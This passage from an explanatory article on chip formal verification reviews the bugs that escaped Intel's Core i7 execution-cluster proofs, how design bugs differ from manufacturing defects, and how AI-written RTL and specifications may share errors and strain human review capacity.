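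They kept some simulation, mainly for early checks and for testing the whole chip, but dropped the usual random tests aimed at coverage goals. Such tests cover little of what a processor does in use. The simulated chip ran at 2 to 3 clock cycles a second and the real one at 2.66 billion, so all the simulation run on a large group of servers equaled a few minutes of real operation.

The proofs missed five bugs that the team later learned of:

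| Bug | Where it was found | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A false signal when negative infinity passed directly to a floating-point store | Silicon | The specification treated the signal as a don't-care |
| Two threads updated a mode bit at once, and both got the same value | Silicon | The team had not yet verified this logic |
| The wrong type of error for some memory accesses | Silicon | The agreed protocol between two clusters was wrong |
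| A false warning that a result was inexact | Whole-chip tests | Code and specification both came from an older project and missed the same change |
| Reading a constant corrupted the result of the next comparison | Whole-chip tests | The team had not yet verified this logic |

Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the bugs to wrong specifications and two to unfinished work; no bug was missed because of an unsound proof. They think that automatically comparing the specifications with the model used in simulation would probably have exposed at least two of the three specification bugs.

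This was the lowest number of bugs to reach silicon from any cluster on the chip, and the work cost about as much as a normal testing team. But the paper doesn't give the numbers for the other clusters, and execution units suit formal methods unusually well. Intel also had years of earlier proofs to build on, so a team starting from nothing should expect a worse result.

### The causes that are missing from Intel's list

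The wrong error type also illustrates a failure between blocks. The execution cluster followed its protocol with the memory cluster exactly, but together they did not do what the instruction set requires. Siemens warns in *Five Signals* that a product can fail in this way even when its blocks are correct and its formal properties pass.

None of the five escapes came from an input that the proofs had wrongly excluded. The team had automatically turned its assumptions about the cluster's inputs into checks that ran during whole-chip simulation. The checks exposed many wrong or too strict assumptions while the engineers could still correct them.

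The team reran a selection of proofs every night and all of them every week, so the escapes were not caused by late changes that nobody rechecked either. The control proofs were not bounded, so no bug escaped because it was too deep for a bounded search. Other companies may well have had escapes of these kinds, but Intel's list can't show how common they are.

Formal verification can miss a fault if none of the checked properties cover it. Formal verification of execution units had been standard at Intel for about two decades when Bar Kama and Kaivola applied the same technique to security in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021). They report finding potential data leaks that nobody had known about, which the earlier proofs had not included a property to detect.

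Many other accounts are too vague to classify as failures of formal verification. In 1997, users discovered that an instruction sequence made the Pentium freeze until someone restarted it. Shirriff suspects an error in the microcode but does not say whether anyone had formally checked it. The FENCE fault in PicoRV32 is similar, because it is unclear whether any of the original proofs covered that instruction.

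### Design bugs and faulty copies

Formal verification can find design bugs, which appear in every chip made from the same masks, but it can't prevent manufacturing defects in individual chips. For example, a flaw in one wire might slow a signal so much that the chip occasionally stores a wrong result without reporting an error. Factories therefore test each chip, and operators of large data centres may keep testing chips in service.

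Running the same calculation on several chips usually shows whether a fault lies in the design or in an individual chip. Nicely tried the failing division on three Pentium computers, and all of them gave the wrong answer while older machines gave the right one, which pointed to the design.

The method is less reliable for faults that depend on electrical conditions. Some early versions of Intel's 386 processor made unpredictable errors in 32-bit multiplication at certain combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. Only some chips failed, as with a manufacturing defect, but the cause was a layout with too little electrical margin. An equivalence check would have passed the design because its logic was correct. Intel sold the faulty chips with the label "16 BIT S/W ONLY".

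### More designs for the same reviewers

AI is likely to increase the number of designs faster than the number of people who can specify and review them. This was already a problem before AI wrote much RTL. In Semiconductor Engineering's article, Cadence's Matt Graham says some companies have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match. Verification takes roughly half of project time in the 2026 survey, so if AI did all the other work instantly but verification didn't speed up, projects would still take about half as long as they do now.

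AI can speed up verification too. According to Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of participants use AI for verification beyond trials, mostly for debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage. Only 9 percent describe it as broadly integrated. The report's definition of AI includes older machine-learning methods.

Writing specifications is harder to speed up safely. It took much of the effort on the Core i7, even though Intel had two volumes of written documentation. The most persistent difficulty was deciding which results were don't-cares, meaning that any value would be acceptable, because the documentation sometimes left a result undefined even though older software relied on a particular value. A language model can draft such a specification, but someone who knows what the software relies on still has to check it.

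It is unclear whether AI models make different errors from people. The bugs in earlier sections look like ones people make, such as a wrong overflow formula or an instruction that should not have run after a jump. Human designers also take risks, and Kaivola and colleagues describe their designers' RTL as often so heavily optimised that it is "almost wrong". No study appears to compare the bugs in AI-written and human-written versions of the same chip.

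AI-generated code and specifications will probably share errors more often than human-written ones. The proofs did not catch Intel's false precision warning because the code and the specification had a common origin. If one model writes the RTL and its assertions, every block has this weakness. Using a second model reduces the risk but does not remove it, since GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same wrong overflow formula.

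Data from finished chips could settle some of this, but no company or research group appears to have published a list of silicon bugs for an AI-written chip. The processor that Cheng and colleagues generated from examples booted Linux. That is a weak test, because the faulty Pentium also ran its operating systems normally. Google's TPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeño contain circuits that AI improved, but a bug count for either whole chip would mostly reflect human work.

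The eleven designs from the student competition may provide a first small sample when the chips return from the factory. The teams would need to report who or what wrote each faulty block and its specification, and what they had proved about the block before manufacture, to allow comparison with Intel's record.
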